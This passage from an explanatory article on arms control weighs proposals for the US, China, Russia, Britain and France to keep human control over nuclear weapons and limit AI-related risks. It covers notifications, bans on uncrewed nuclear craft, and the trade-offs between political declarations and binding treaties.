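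The national reviews need no negotiation. NTI wants each country to regularly examine its nuclear weapons and the systems around them for ways that AI could cause a failure. Jiang recommends something similar and adds that countries should build parallel systems so that one fault can't disable the whole system. Countries could share any lessons they felt able to discuss.

Most countries would give up little by signing a statement on human control. But Horowitz and Scharre note that it would rule out fully automatic retaliation, which a government might want if it feared losing its leaders in a first strike. Such a government might refuse to sign, or sign and cheat. They think the cheating would do little harm to a rival, because most countries would sign only if they already kept humans in charge.

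Russia's view of a ban on uncrewed nuclear craft would depend on how the ban defined them. Horowitz and Scharre would prohibit only craft that can return, such as bombers and submarines, and exempt one-way weapons such as missiles. Poseidon is essentially a giant torpedo, so Russia could probably keep it, although Russian officials have also talked about an uncrewed nuclear bomber. Jiang would start by keeping uncrewed nuclear platforms out of the Taiwan Strait, the South China Sea and other hotspots. That would be easy for Washington and Beijing, since neither is known to have any. He would end with a treaty against autonomous vehicles that deliver nuclear weapons, which might well cover Poseidon.

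The Moscow column is the least certain. NTI says that Russia wants renewed talks on strategic stability but insists that further progress on nuclear risks depends on a change in US support for Ukraine. Measures that extend agreements Russia already keeps, such as those on launch notices, therefore have the best chance.

### Britain and France

The Shenzhen declaration doesn't invite Britain and France to the dialogue, but Russian officials have previously wanted them in any multilateral talks on nuclear arms. ECFR expects both to be reluctant, partly because their arsenals are small. Both governments also fear that Washington might make concessions on Ukraine in exchange for Russian cooperation.

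They could join the notification measures with little difficulty, since both already announce missile and space launches under the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary agreement on ballistic missiles. Their joining might make the measures more attractive to China. ECFR thinks that new risk reduction centres in Europe would be especially useful given the tension with Russia. Both countries have also kept the broader promise of human control, which covers the information that reaches a leader, so they could press the other three to adopt it.

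Limits would be harder to agree on than notifications. ECFR thinks a cap on missiles and bombers would hardly constrain the two countries and might be acceptable to them, at least in the short term. But Kimball's freeze would stop France from enlarging its arsenal, as President Emmanuel Macron announced in March 2026 that it would. If the two countries joined for notifications first, a hotline would not have to wait for agreement on the size of the French arsenal.

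### Treaties, declarations and the risk of stopping early

Lawfare attributes the renewed interest in confidence-building measures to the difficulty of agreeing on treaties, or even keeping them. Political declarations are quicker to agree on, and governments can revise them as technology changes. Being easy to revise may matter less than it seems, because Perry World House argues that armed forces absorb AI slowly, so the systems an agreement covers would take years to settle.

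A declaration is also easier to abandon than a binding agreement. Trump revoked the previous administration's AI guidance with one memorandum, and a future president could drop a joint statement the same way. But a binding agreement doesn't always need a long ratification. The 1971 agreement took effect on the day the two governments signed it, and a clause on false alarms could too. Limits on nuclear forces would probably need a full treaty, because each side would give up more and want stronger assurance that its rival's next leader would comply.

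Kimball is more worried that leaders will settle for easy declarations. The five recognised nuclear powers have held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament. Their 2022 statement at least expressed a wish to work towards a world without nuclear weapons, but the Shenzhen declaration does not. This suggests that repeating a principle isn't enough to produce limits.

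It is less clear that declarations prevent limits. Trump let New START expire and, according to Kimball, turned down Putin's offer to keep to its central limits, although he had no new declaration to offer in their place. In 1971 the superpowers signed their accidents agreement during the SALT talks, and eight months later they signed limits on missiles and defences. Small measures are more likely to replace limits when nobody is negotiating anything larger. The United States and Russia could reduce that risk by reopening talks on their own arsenals while all three countries worked on notifications, so that neither set of talks had to wait for the other.
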